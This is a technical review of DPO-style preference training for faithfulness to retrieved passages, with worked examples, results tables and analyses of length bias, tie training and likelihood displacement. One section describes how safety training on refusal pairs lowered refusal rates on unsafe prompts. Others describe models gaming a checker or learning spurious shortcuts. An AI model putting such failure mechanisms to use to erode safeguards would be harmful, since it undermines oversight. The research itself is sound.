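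Across three models and four sets of questions, Wu and colleagues report average gains over the untrained models of 14 points in short answers, 50 in citation recall and 40 in citation precision. On ASQA, SFT accounts for nearly all of the gain in recall. DPO itself adds about 8 points in completeness, 2 in recall and 7 in precision. Even the citation gains need some caution, because TRUE both corrected the citations for training and scored them in the test, so a generator could learn to satisfy that particular checker.

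The order of the stages mattered a lot. When Llama-2-7B trained on the noise pairs straight after SFT, its score fell from 38% to 26% on ASQA and from 69% to 38% on TriviaQA. Mixing the noise and completeness pairs in one stage gave 34% on ASQA. Wu and colleagues argue that a model has to learn to use passages before it can learn which ones to ignore. This is plausible, but they tested different orders on only one model.

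In *ROSERAG*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues generate both answers with the same small model and the same passages. For the preferred answer, they give the model the correct answer and ask it to explain how to reach it, then keep the explanation only if it leads the model to that answer. The rejected answer is what the model writes without seeing the correct one. They sample several of each, then pair the preferred answer to which the model assigns the lowest probability with the rejected answer to which it assigns the highest, so that each pair targets a confident mistake. They train with ORPO, a relative of DPO that adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model.

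On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's exact-match score from 27.2% to 34.8%. Without the selection step the score was 30.6%, and with the selection reversed it was 26.6%. The test had 500 questions, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

This recipe has a serious weakness for training faithfulness, though, because its label depends on whether an explanation reaches the right answer. The prompt allows an informed guess when the passages are insufficient, and an explanation written backwards from a known answer is a post-rationalisation of the kind that Wallat and colleagues describe. The preferred answer can therefore contain the kind of unsupported step that faithfulness training is meant to remove.

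### Reordering the same passages

*Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds mistakes by shuffling the passages. Five passages have 120 possible orders, and the order should not change what they support. But even when the passage containing the answer stayed first, rearranging the others led Llama-3-8B to a wrong answer in 51% of cases.

Writing and labelling an answer to every question for each of the 120 orders of the retrieved sources would take too long. The researchers therefore record, for each order, the model's internal state just before it answers, and group similar states. The model then writes one answer per group, which cuts the labelling work to about a third. Training on the answers from all 120 orders instead improved average accuracy by less than a point.

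Software compares the sampled answers with the reference answer. If the model is right for some orders of the passages and wrong for others, its most frequent right answer is preferred to its most frequent wrong answer. If it is always wrong and the passages lack the answer, "I don't know" is preferred to the most frequent wrong answer. If it is always wrong but the passages contain the answer, the reference answer is preferred to "I don't know". Questions that the model always gets right produce no pairs.

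The mixed cases are the most valuable part. In each of these pairs, both answers come from the model itself and the passages are identical. With one search system, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 53% after training on all the pairs, 43% after training without the mixed cases, and 45% with no training. The labels still reflect correctness, however, so a right answer the model recalled from its training data counts as much as one it read from a passage.

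Training raised the share of Llama-3-8B's responses that contained the reference answer from 46% to 52%, averaged over three sets of questions and two search systems. For the newer Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 48% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO on Llama-3-8B, using wrong answers sampled without reordering the passages, and the average was 50%. Most of the improvement therefore came from DPO on right and wrong answers, and reordering added about two points. Ordinary DPO did better in one of the six tests. Sensitivity to passage order also remained high. When the answer was in the first passage, the rate of wrong answers from reordering fell from 51% to 28%, but when it was in the last, the rate fell only from 84% to 73%.

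### Making new pairs in every round

Wang and colleagues make new pairs in each of five rounds to keep up with the model's changing mistakes. Each round uses 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, with a document for each question.

Each round starts with the model answering every question twice, once with the document and once without it. The answer written with the document is preferred. A method called SSFO uses the same contrast. After training on these pairs, the model answers again with the document, and its new answer is preferred to the previous version's answer. This second step can repeat once before the next round begins.

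One of their examples asks how to copy pictures from a computer to an SD card. The document explains how to take the card out of a camera and plug it into a card reader, and the preferred answer repeats those steps. The answer written without the document says to connect the card and select the pictures to copy, which is sensible advice and arguably closer to what the user wanted. It is the rejected answer because it doesn't come from the document. In the second step the contrast is subtler, since both answers are written with the document and one follows it more closely.

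A newer answer isn't always more faithful than an older one, so a support checker scores both. Wang and colleagues discard the pair unless the preferred answer scores higher by a set margin, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 depending on the step and the round. The method needs no human labels, but it depends on the checker. The margin should remove many of the close calls that the checker gets wrong, but not the pairs where it scores the less faithful answer much higher.

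After five rounds of the new method, Llama-3-8B gave the passage's answer to 90% of Natural Questions items with altered passages, up from 74%. A model trained with Context-DPO reached 83%. With the original passages, the new method raised the score from 80% to 92%, while Context-DPO again reached 83%, so the benefit isn't limited to altered passages. Qwen2.5-7B gained less, and on ConFiQA's fully altered chains it reached only 43%, compared with 47% for Context-DPO.

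Wang and colleagues say that their starting model had already received some fine-tuning for faithfulness, so the pairs may not account for the whole gain in these comparisons. The tests also mostly check whether the response contains a short reference answer, so they would pass the bridge answer with the right date and the invented strike.

When the researchers removed the comparisons between successive versions, Llama and Mistral improved more slowly and levelled off at a lower score. When they also removed the checker, Llama and Qwen improved more slowly, but Mistral hadn't benefited from the filtering, possibly because it discarded too many pairs. These experiments show that the extra pairs are useful, but finding out how much depends on the pairs being fresh would require a run with equally many pairs from the original model.

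Wang and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. It multiplies the difference in implicit reward by a factor that is larger when the preferred answer draws more on the document than on its own earlier words. Training progressed faster in the early rounds, but final scores were better on some tests and worse on others.

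### How much the rejected answer adds to imitation

SFT needs only preferred answers, so building pairs is worthwhile only if the rejected answers add something. The comparison by Wu and colleagues is more informative on this than the one in *Context-DPO*, because SFT demonstrably worked in their first stage. After that stage, more SFT on the preferred completeness answers raised Llama-2-7B's score on ASQA only from 38.0% to 38.9%, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 44.0%. The preferred answers came from the same procedure as the earlier SFT data, so there was little left to learn by imitating them. The rejected answers added information about what the generator was still leaving out. When training moved on to the noise pairs, SFT lowered the score to 32.2%, while DPO raised it to 46.4%.

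Preference pairs can improve a generator even when the rejected answers come from a different model. Wu and colleagues sampled every rejected answer from Llama-2-7B and used the same pairs to train Llama-3-8B, whose ASQA score rose from 38.5% after SFT to 47.0% after DPO.

Other evidence that rejected answers help is weaker. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B reached an average accuracy of 50% with ordinary DPO and 42% with SFT, but SFT was a weak baseline because it had lowered the model's accuracy from 46%. Liu and colleagues varied the weight of the preference term. A moderate weight did better than pure SFT, but a weight above 0.5 reduced accuracy, which they attribute to the model neglecting the preferred answers. Together with the small gains over SFT in *RAC*, these results suggest that rejected answers usually help, but that the benefit over a well-trained SFT model is more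 often a few points than the 30 or more that Bi and colleagues found.

The results in the table come from different tests and scoring rules, so they can't rank the recipes.

| Recipe | Source of the label | What differs within a pair | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered passages (Bi and colleagues) | The altered fact | The facts, in otherwise matching templates | Qwen2-7B follows the passage on 74% of single-fact questions, up from 24% |
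| Passages hidden for some tokens (Kebir and colleagues) | The way the text was generated | Grounding, and often the form of the question | 1.1 to 2.6 points more support than SFT alone |
| Passages removed or noise added (Wu and colleagues) | Reference answers and an entailment model | Completeness and writer, or only a citation | Llama-2-7B includes 46% of ASQA short answers, against 38% after SFT |
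| Explanations written with a hint (Liu and colleagues) | The reference answer | Reasoning with and without the answer in the prompt | Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 35% on HotpotQA, up from 27% |
| Reordered passages (Zhang and colleagues) | The reference answer and whether the passages contain it | A right and a wrong answer, or an answer and a refusal | Llama-3-8B averages 52% accuracy, against 50% with ordinary DPO |
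| New pairs in every round (Wang and colleagues) | The way the text was generated, then a support checker | Access to the document, or one round of training | Llama-3-8B follows 90% of altered passages, up from 74% |

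## What a comparison between two answers can and cannot teach

In most of these recipes, the preferred and rejected answers differ in several ways at once. In Wu and colleagues' completeness pairs, for example, they differ in both completeness and style. The label marks one answer as better without giving a reason, so DPO can credit the completeness, the style or any mixture of the two. The argument for faithfulness goes like this:

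1. DPO fits the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt.
2. A label fixes which answer should get the higher reward, but not which of its properties should earn it.
3. In many sets of pairs, the better-supported answer also tends to have some other property, such as greater length.
4. If the two properties always occur together, any split of the credit that adds up to the same total fits the labels equally well.
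5. These splits lead to different behaviour when the model can write an answer that has one property without the other.

### Splitting the credit between support and length

Suppose the reward for an answer is

r = s · support + l · length

where support is 1 if the passages support the whole answer and 0 otherwise, length is the number of sentences, and training has to find the weights s and l. In every pair, one answer is supported and a sentence longer than the other, and judges prefer it 90% of the time. Its reward is higher by s + l. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(s + l) must therefore equal 0.9, which gives s + l = 2.2. The pairs contain no other information about the two weights.

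The last column of the table shows how likely each split is to rank a supported answer above an unsupported one that is a sentence longer.

| Split of the credit | s | l | Fit to the training pairs | Supported answer beats a longer, unsupported one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Equal | 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 50% |
| Length only | 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |
| Length, with a penalty for support | −1.1 | 3.3 | 90% | 1% |

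The labels don't favour any of these splits, but a real training run will still settle on one. Gradient descent from zero raises both weights at the same rate here, and both end at 1.1. If the supported answers were three sentences longer instead of one, each step would raise l three times as fast as s, and length would eventually account for 90% of the difference in reward. A language model has no explicit weights like these, but length still seems likely to get too much of the credit because it is much easier to detect than support, which requires comparing the answer with the passages.

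A model can learn the intended rule even from ambiguous pairs. In the Context-DPO pairs, the preferred answer always follows an altered passage, so it contradicts the real facts. "Follow the passage" and "contradict what you know" therefore fit these pairs equally well. The trained model seems to have mostly learned to follow the passage, since it still followed unaltered passages in Wang and colleagues' tests.

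### What happened with length

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on human preferences between dialogue responses and between summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred responses were on average 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, and many were longer than almost anything in the training pairs. Lower values of β made the answers even longer.

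These figures show that a small difference within pairs can become a large change in behaviour. A positive weight on length rewards every extra sentence, and few answers in the pairs were long enough to show where that reward should stop. The figures can't show how much of the effect was misplaced credit, because the people who chose the answers may have liked longer ones.

Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract α points of reward per token in the original aim. The algebra that leads to DPO then goes through as before, and the loss for a pair becomes

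loss = −log σ( gap in implicit reward + α · (length of a − length of b) )

where a is the preferred answer. If a is longer, the added term already explains part of its win, and the model has less to learn from the pair. If a is shorter, the model has more to learn. This kept answers much closer to the length that the model wrote after SFT, with no significant change in how often GPT-4 preferred them to the answers in the data.

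Plain DPO could match this length only with a β of 0.5, and GPT-4 then preferred its answers less often, by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. A high β limits every change, including useful ones, so a penalty on length alone is a better way to control length.

Later methods normalise length in the loss, or train reward models that score length separately from quality. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* treats length, an agreeable tone and flattery as instances of one problem. A length penalty works only if someone has already identified length as the source of the bias, and in faithfulness data the source could as easily be the number of citations or a cautious tone.

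### Matching the answers

A more general solution is to build pairs that separate the two properties. If both answers have the same length and only one is supported, their rewards differ by s alone. Suppose the data above also include pairs like this:

- if judges choose the supported answer 90% of the time, then s = 2.2 and l = 0, so length earned nothing
- if they choose it 75% of the time, then s = 1.1 and l = 1.1, so length earned half the credit
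- if they choose it 50% of the time, then s = 0 and l = 2.2, so the judges were following length all along

The matched pairs show what the judges rewarded, but they don't correct it. In the second case, a model trained on all the pairs will learn, correctly, that these judges prefer longer answers. To prevent this, every pair has to be matched on length, so that length never helps to predict the winner. In the linear example, l would then keep its starting value. This doesn't always hold for language models. Pham and colleagues found that DPO made a model copy somewhat more even when the two answers in each pair copied about equally.

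Matching answers on every feature is impossible, and strict matching wastes data. A team that keeps only pairs of equal length may lose most of the answers it paid to label.

### Training on ties

A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in something that shouldn't matter, such as a short sentence and a wordier one that give the same opening date for a bridge. Developers often throw ties away. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites Llama 3 and Qwen2 as models whose developers kept only clear preferences.

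Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, instead add ties to the training data and pick the "preferred" answer at random. In the linear example, the two answers in a tie differ in reward by l, and each wins half the time, so l must be 0. Since s + l = 2.2, all the credit then goes to support. If m is the gap in implicit reward between two tied answers, their average loss over both possible labels is

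−½ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

This is 0.69 when m is 0 and 1.13 when m is 2 or −2, so any preference for the wordier or the shorter answer increases the loss.

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the work, compares training on ties with training on pairs in which a short, good answer beats a long, bad one. Such pairs push harder against length, but they keep pushing after the model's preference for length reaches zero and can leave it averse to length. They also require someone to identify the property in advance, whereas ties act on any property that differs between the two answers.

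In the main test, Llama-3.2-1B chose between two invented hotels. The right choice depended on features including price, distance and star rating, but in training, irrelevant details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby correlated almost perfectly with quality. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time when that correlation held, but only 64% when it was reversed. Adding pairs of equally good hotels that differed strongly in the irrelevant details raised the reversed score to 87% and left the original score at 92%. Equally good pairs that differed little in those details raised the reversed score only to 77%.

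Oddly, the model trained on high-contrast ties scored 83% when the irrelevant details had no relation to quality, lower than its score when the correlation was reversed. A model that ignored these details should do equally well on both tests, so either training taught the model to use them in the opposite direction or the two tests differed in difficulty.

Some ties help much more than others. If a model already gives two tied answers equal implicit reward, training on them changes nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (*Selective Tie Learning*, 2026) therefore run DPO without ties first, then choose the ties with the largest gap in implicit reward under that model. In a similar hotel test, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92% accuracy under a reversed correlation, compared with 75% for 500 random ties. In another test, where safe responses should have won regardless of how many emojis they contained,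 the chosen ties scored 68% and the random ties 59%.

This selection rule could backfire on real answers. The tied answers in the experiments differ only in irrelevant details, so a large gap is always a mistake by the model. But if a support checker rates two answers as equally faithful, a large gap may mean that the model detected an invented claim that the checker missed. Choosing the largest gaps would then fill the training set with the checker's errors. The paper leaves open how to build reliable ties.

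Chen and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with ties in machine translation. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence, took the two with the closest quality scores, and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. Adding these pairs lowered translation quality with ordinary DPO, but not when they replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with one that gives ties their own probability. This doesn't contradict the hotel results, because Chen and colleagues did not label the pairs at random, and they measured ordinary quality rather than performance after a correlation reverses. But it suggests that ties with random labels are not interchangeable with weak preferences.

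DPO also limits what ties can do. Its implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so a reward gap of zero means that the odds between the two answers are the same as in the reference model. If SFT has already made the model wordy, ties will keep it wordy. They can only counteract the wordiness that the other preference pairs would add.

### One label for several sentences

In the bridge answer with the strike, the passages support the sentence that gives the date but not the one about the strike. But a model writes an answer in order, so the log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, each given the text before it. The same goes for the implicit reward:

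β log(π(y)/ref(y)) = β · [ change for sentence 1 + change for sentence 2 + … ]

If an answer containing a correct date is rejected, DPO pushes down the log-probability of the whole answer, including the date. It also pushes up any invented claims in a preferred answer.

Comparisons between whole answers can still teach a model to invent less, though the signal is diluted. Correct sentences appear in both preferred and rejected answers, so training raises their probability in some pairs and lowers it in others, and these effects partly cancel. Invented claims appear more often in rejected answers, so they lose probability overall.

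*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a label for each sentence adds. It tests facts recalled from memory, with no passages in the prompt, but the problem is the same. Llama-3.1-8B writes several answers to each question, and a second model marks each sentence as correct or incorrect. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer. Mask-DPO then computes the loss from only the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences in the rejected one. The other sentences remain as context but do not contribute to the loss.

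| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct sentences (%), same checker as in training | Correct facts (%), separate checker |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2 | 19.4 |
| DPO with whole-answer labels | 68.4 | 23.4 |
| DPO with sentence labels | 77.5 | 25.6 |

Training on whole-answer labels therefore achieved most of what training on sentence labels did. The mask added 9 points when scored by the checker that had also labelled the training data, but only 2 when scored by the separate one. On questions about people's lives, which were not in the training data, the share of correct facts rose from 30% to 39%. Part of this gain came from stating fewer facts, as correct facts per answer fell from 17 to 12 and incorrect ones from 32 to 15.

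A sentence label doesn't show which part of the sentence is wrong. If a sentence mentions a real delay and an invented strike, a mask treats both the same way. The label also doesn't show why the sentence is bad. If invented sentences tend to contain more adjectives, a model can learn to avoid adjectives.

Another experiment in the same paper shows the risk of pairing answers written from different prompts. The model wrote the preferred answers with a reference document in its prompt and the rejected answers without one. The preferred answers should have been more accurate, but training on the pairs lowered the share of correct sentences from 49% to 39%. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference in prompts. The trained model also wrote about 2,220 sentences on the test questions, up from about 940 before training, which suggests a more specific cause. It may have learned to write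 answers as detailed as those based on a document, without having a document to draw on. Wang and colleagues used a similar contrast successfully, but their model also had the document in its prompt when it answered the test questions.

### Two bad answers, and answers in no pair

A preference label ranks two answers without establishing that either is good. Suppose one answer invents a strike to explain why a bridge was delayed, and the other invents both a strike and a bribery scandal. The first is better, so DPO will raise its probability relative to the second, even though it is also unfaithful to the sources.

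Adding a pair in which the faithful answer is preferred to the one with the strike solves this problem, because the pairs then rank all three answers. But pairs sampled from a weak model may include no faithful answer. Mask-DPO drops a pair if the preferred answer has no correct sentences, so a preferred answer can still be mostly wrong. A stricter rule would require the preferred answer to pass an absolute test of support as well as be better than the other answer. That would remove many of the hardest questions from the training data, because the model rarely answers them faithfully.

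DPO also does not directly constrain answers that appear in no pair. The table shows two possible models after training on a single pair comparing the faithful answer with the one with the strike. For simplicity, it assumes that the five bridge answers are the only possible ones.

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful (preferred) | 27% | 27% |
| With the strike (rejected) | 3% | 3% |
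| Copied | 50% | 10% |
| Vacuous | 10% | 10% |
| Needless refusal | 10% | 50% |

Both models have the same loss, although one mostly copies and the other mostly refuses. The KL penalty in the original objective would distinguish between them because it covers every answer the model might write. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers in its pairs. The probabilities of all other answers depend on how the network generalises, which usually works well enough but is not guaranteed to. Most of the double-length answers that Park and colleagues observed were outside the training pairs, few of which contained anything like them.

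### Whether more data solves the problem

A large, varied data set can partly separate the effects of support (s) and length (l), because the supported answer won't always be the longer one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pairs set a short, supported answer against a longer, unsupported one, and that judges care only about support. These pairs give an estimate of s − l, and the other 950 give an estimate of s + l. Together they put l at about zero, with a standard error of 0.24. With 100,000 pairs in the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.02, so little of the judges' preference can be wrongly attributed to length.

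Moya and colleagues, in their work on spurious correlations, argue that even unlimited data from the same source is not enough. They analyse DPO with a linear reward and assume that no properties are perfectly correlated, so that the data determine every weight. While the model is still close to its reference, the best weights w satisfy

Σw = (2/β) · μ

Here μ is the average difference in each property between the preferred and rejected answers, and Σ is the matrix of average products of these differences. Moya and colleagues prove that an irrelevant property generally gets some weight if it is more common in preferred answers, or if it tends to occur with a property that matters. μ and Σ describe the source of the pairs, so collecting more pairs from that source changes neither.

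The general claim above has an important exception. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and care only about support, then for small differences in reward, μ is half of Σ times the judges' true weights. Substituting this into the equation gives w = (true weights)/β, with zero weight on length. The 1,000 pairs above are an example of this exception, and more data does help in that case.

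Real judges and models probably don't fit the exception. Many judges favour longer answers even when support is equal, and collecting more of their labels only gives a more precise estimate of that bias. Models also detect support imperfectly. If a model misses some invented claims, and longer answers in its training data tend to be better supported, then length helps it predict the preferred answer no matter how many pairs it is trained on.

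Experiments with a small neural network, using artificial data built to contain a strong correlation, support this pessimistic view. According to the blog post on tie training, the network's accuracy when that correlation was reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy reached about 70%. Because the data were artificial, the experiments show that the problem can persist but don't measure how large it is in ordinary preference data.

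More varied data helps only if it varies in the right way. Gu and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size, one with three questions on each of 894 topics and the other with one question on each of 2,682. The share of correct sentences reached 65% with the first and 69% with the second, so the wider range of topics helped. But if longer answers are better supported on every topic, adding topics will not separate length from support. A few hundred pairs in which a short faithful answer beats a long unfaithful one would do more to separate the two.

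Even well-chosen pairs can teach a model only what the judges who label them notice. A commenter on the blog post asked about judges who reward answers that merely look good. The reply was that ties can teach a model to ignore only what fools a quick judge but not a careful one. Someone therefore has to check the source passages closely for at least some of the pairs, because if all the judges skim, two answers can look equally faithful when only one is.

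### Teaching one error at a time

The training signal is clearest when the two answers in a pair differ only in the error. Suppose both answers begin "The Ostrey Bridge opened in May 1932." The preferred answer continues "It was eight months late", and the rejected one continues "A strike at the steelworks had delayed it." The first sentence adds the same amount to both implicit rewards, so it cancels when DPO subtracts one from the other. The loss therefore depends only on the two continuations, even without a mask or sentence labels. Each update makes the preferred continuation more likely relative to the rejected one after the shared first sentence.

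Wu and colleagues' citation pairs work this way, and adding them made the model's citations more precise. The templates in Context-DPO come close, but a name changed early in an answer also affects the probability of the words after it, so identical endings don't cancel exactly.

Even this pair leaves open what the model should avoid. It could learn to stop mentioning strikes, to stop giving causes, or to stop giving causes that the passages don't contain. Only the last is faithfulness, and it depends on the passages as well as the answer. Keeping both answers and changing the passage isolates it. For example, if answer a gives a strike as the cause of the delay and answer b gives a flood, then a is preferred when the passage reports a strike, and b is preferred when it reports a flood.

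Let u(y) be everything in the reward that depends on the answer alone, including its length, its tone and how plausible it sounds. The differences in reward are then

- with the strike passage: s + u(a) − u(b)
- with the flood passage: s + u(b) − u(a)

These add up to 2s, and the effects of the answers alone cancel, including those of properties nobody measured. A model that always prefers longer answers, or always rates a strike as more likely than a flood, will get one of the two pairs wrong. To get both right, it has to use the passage, but it could do that just by matching words, since "strike" appears in one passage and "flood" in the other.

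## When training lowers the probability of the preferred answer

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer, sometimes drastically, as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls more. This can happen even with pairs that differ in one fact, which give DPO a clear signal. Researchers call it likelihood displacement. Since probabilities add up to one, other answers must become more likely, and these may be more faithful than the preferred answer or much less faithful.

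### How the loss can fall while both answers lose

In the worked example of the DPO loss, changes of −4 and −8 in the two log-probabilities gave the same loss as changes of +1 and −3. But the changes of −4 and −8 would leave the faithful bridge answer about 55 times less likely than before training.

A drop in the preferred answer's probability matters mainly because close paraphrases tend to become less likely too. Any single wording has a tiny probability to begin with. Suppose that faithful answers in all their wordings start at 30%, answers with the strike also start at 30%, and everything else shares the remaining 40%. Training could move faithful answers to 45% and answers with the strike to 5%, or it could move them to 9% and 1%. In both cases the odds are nine to one and, with β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.59. But in the second case other answers make up 90% of what the model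 writes, and the loss doesn't depend on what they are.

Training can end up there because both answers depend on the same weights. Write g(a) for the gradient of log π(a), the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the preferred answer's log-probability fastest, and g(b) for the same thing for the rejected answer. DPO moves the weights along g(a) − g(b), so after a small step

change in log π(a) ∝ |g(a)|² − g(a)·g(b)

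The first term comes from pushing a up, and the second is the side effect on a of pushing b down. If g(a) = (3, 1) and g(b) = (5, 0), the change is 10 − 15 = −5 for a, the preferred answer, and −10 for b, the rejected one. Both fall, but the gap between them grows by 5.

Training lowers the preferred answer's probability only if the rejected answer's gradient, g(b), is longer than the preferred answer's, g(a), however similar their directions are. If the two have the same length, g(a)·g(b) can't exceed |g(a)|². g(b) tends to be longer when the rejected answer has more tokens or when the model already gives it a low probability. Low-probability rejected answers become more common as training goes on. This is consistent with *ACPO* (2026), which found that in models that handle images and text, the implicit reward of the preferred answer under DPO rose briefly and then declined steadily.

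Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call a related mechanism the squeezing effect. Suppose four words could come next, with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, and training pushes down the last one. A gradient step of size 1 on the scores behind these probabilities gives 82%, 14%, 3% and 1%. The second word loses almost a third of its probability although training did not target it, and only the most likely word gains. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises the effect as DPO lowering the probability of everything except the model's most confident response. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the effect intensifies once the rejected answer is already improbable. If the model's most likely answer is a memorised one that contradicts the passage, squeezing would make the model less faithful.

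### Measuring similarity inside the model

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, looked for a way to tell in advance which pairs cause displacement. Before each token, a language model condenses the prompt and the answer so far into a vector called the hidden embedding, and it predicts the next token from that vector. Let H(a) be the sum of these vectors over all the tokens of the preferred answer, and H(b) the sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

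CHES = H(a)·H(b) − |H(a)|²

This score is the earlier expression with its sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients, so a high score predicts a fall in the preferred answer's probability. The full theory weights each product of two vectors by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive and set them all to one.

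To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two general preference data sets, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group. In the main data set, the probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the groups with low scores. Edit distance, which counts how many tokens differ between the two answers, was not a useful predictor. Part of the score's success may come from length. Hidden embeddings mostly point in similar directions, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score, and the pairs with high scores often had longer rejected answers.

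Displacement also appears with answers of one word, where length plays no part. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt that asks whether they agree with a statement:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Lowest probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 3%, from 99% | "yes" in other spellings |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 39%, from 98% | Included "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
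| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 1%, from 85% | Included "Yes" |

They call a shift benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse. Only the shift in the "Yes over No" row is benign.

The output vectors explain why the preferred answer can lose probability. The model scores each token z by taking the dot product of its output vector W(z) and the hidden embedding. Training on a pair of one-word answers, where a is preferred and b is rejected, moves the hidden embedding along W(a) − W(b). If the two answers are "Sure" and "Yes", the part of their vectors that expresses agreement largely cancels, and the remaining direction can raise the scores of words unrelated to agreement.

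*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), however, reports that one gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of both the preferred answer and similar answers. The paper suggests that displacement may come from this spillover when training covers many related answers. Razin and colleagues' tests show that displacement doesn't require a large data set, but they used full training runs and some nearly synonymous words, so the two findings are compatible.

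### How training on refusals reduced refusals

The best-known case of catastrophic displacement comes from safety training on small open models from 2024. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt and labelled refusals as better than compliance. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model selected the preferred one. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

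DPO on these pairs lowered the models' refusal rates, although it should have raised them. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the others, and compliant responses became more likely.

Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates above their starting point. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back, so the method requires discarding at least 85% of the data. Most of the high-scoring pairs contained two refusals or two compliant answers, so dropping such pairs by their labels might have worked about as well without any scoring. The connection with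 similarity has held up, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still cites it as an explanation of displacement.

### When the probability moves to the passages

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSFO*, argue that displacement can help when a model answers from passages. Their method, self-supervised faithfulness optimisation, needs no human labels or stronger model. For each question from MS MARCO, the model writes the preferred answer with a passage in its prompt and the rejected answer from the question alone. The method drops pairs whose rejected answer is "I don't know". In training, both answers follow the prompt that contains the passage. The paper reports 643 to 966 pairs per model but only 900 questions, which can't produce 966 pairs at one pair per question.

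The preferred answer is imperfect because a model given a passage still mixes in information it learned in earlier training. The rejected answer contains only that learned information. In one example about cleaning a computer screen, the preferred answer follows the passage in warning against paper towels, while the rejected one gives general advice about soft cloths and liquids.

During training, both answers lost probability. To work out what gained, Tang and colleagues borrow a result from Razin and colleagues. Let c be the next token that the passage suggests and p the one that memory suggests. Apart from a term that is the same for every token, the log-probability of a token z then changes in proportion to

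W(z)·(W(c) − W(p))

Words from the passage should have output vectors close to W(c) and far from W(p), so training raises their probability. It lowers the probability of words from the model's memory and barely changes that of unrelated words. By this argument, training also lowers the probability of the remembered parts of the preferred answer, so the model can become more faithful to the passage than the answers it learned from.

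One test used MemoTrap, which asks for familiar proverbs with an unfamiliar ending. For example, a prompt might ask for a quote that ends in "right" and begin it with "If you want a thing done right, do it", where the memorised ending is "yourself". After training, the requested word was more probable on average and the memorised word less probable, with a correlation of −0.58 between the two changes. Other words barely changed. This is decent evidence about the deciding word, but MemoTrap contains instructions rather than retrieved passages, and the two words in each proverb are very different, which is where the argument works best.

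### A loss that encourages the fall

Tang and colleagues then changed the loss to push harder against the rejected answer:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(a)/ref(a)) − λ · β log(π(b)/ref(b)) ), with λ above 1

With λ = 1 this is ordinary DPO. With λ = 1.5, changes of +1 and −3 in the bridge example give a loss of 0.46, while changes of −4 and −8 give 0.37, so the loss is now lower when both answers become less probable. Setting λ to a value other than 1 also breaks the derivation of DPO, because the term β log Z cancels only if both rewards have the same weight. λ is therefore a practical adjustment without the original link to the Bradley-Terry model.

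Raising λ from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the score on NQ-Swap, a set of Natural Questions items with altered passages, from 77.2% to 78.8%, and the score on MemoTrap from 74.8% to 76.5%. The main comparison reports different scores, shown below as the percentage of responses that contain the expected answer.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Context-DPO | SSFO | SSFO with λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap | 73.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
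| Llama-3-8B | MemoTrap | 73.6 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NQ-Swap | 79.4 | 82.1 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MemoTrap | 54.2 | 55.3 | 57.7 | 60.8 |
| Mistral-7B | NQ-Swap | 67.8 | 79.6 | 86.7 | 85.5 |
| Mistral-7B | MemoTrap | 34.3 | 33.2 | 37.2 | 46.9 |

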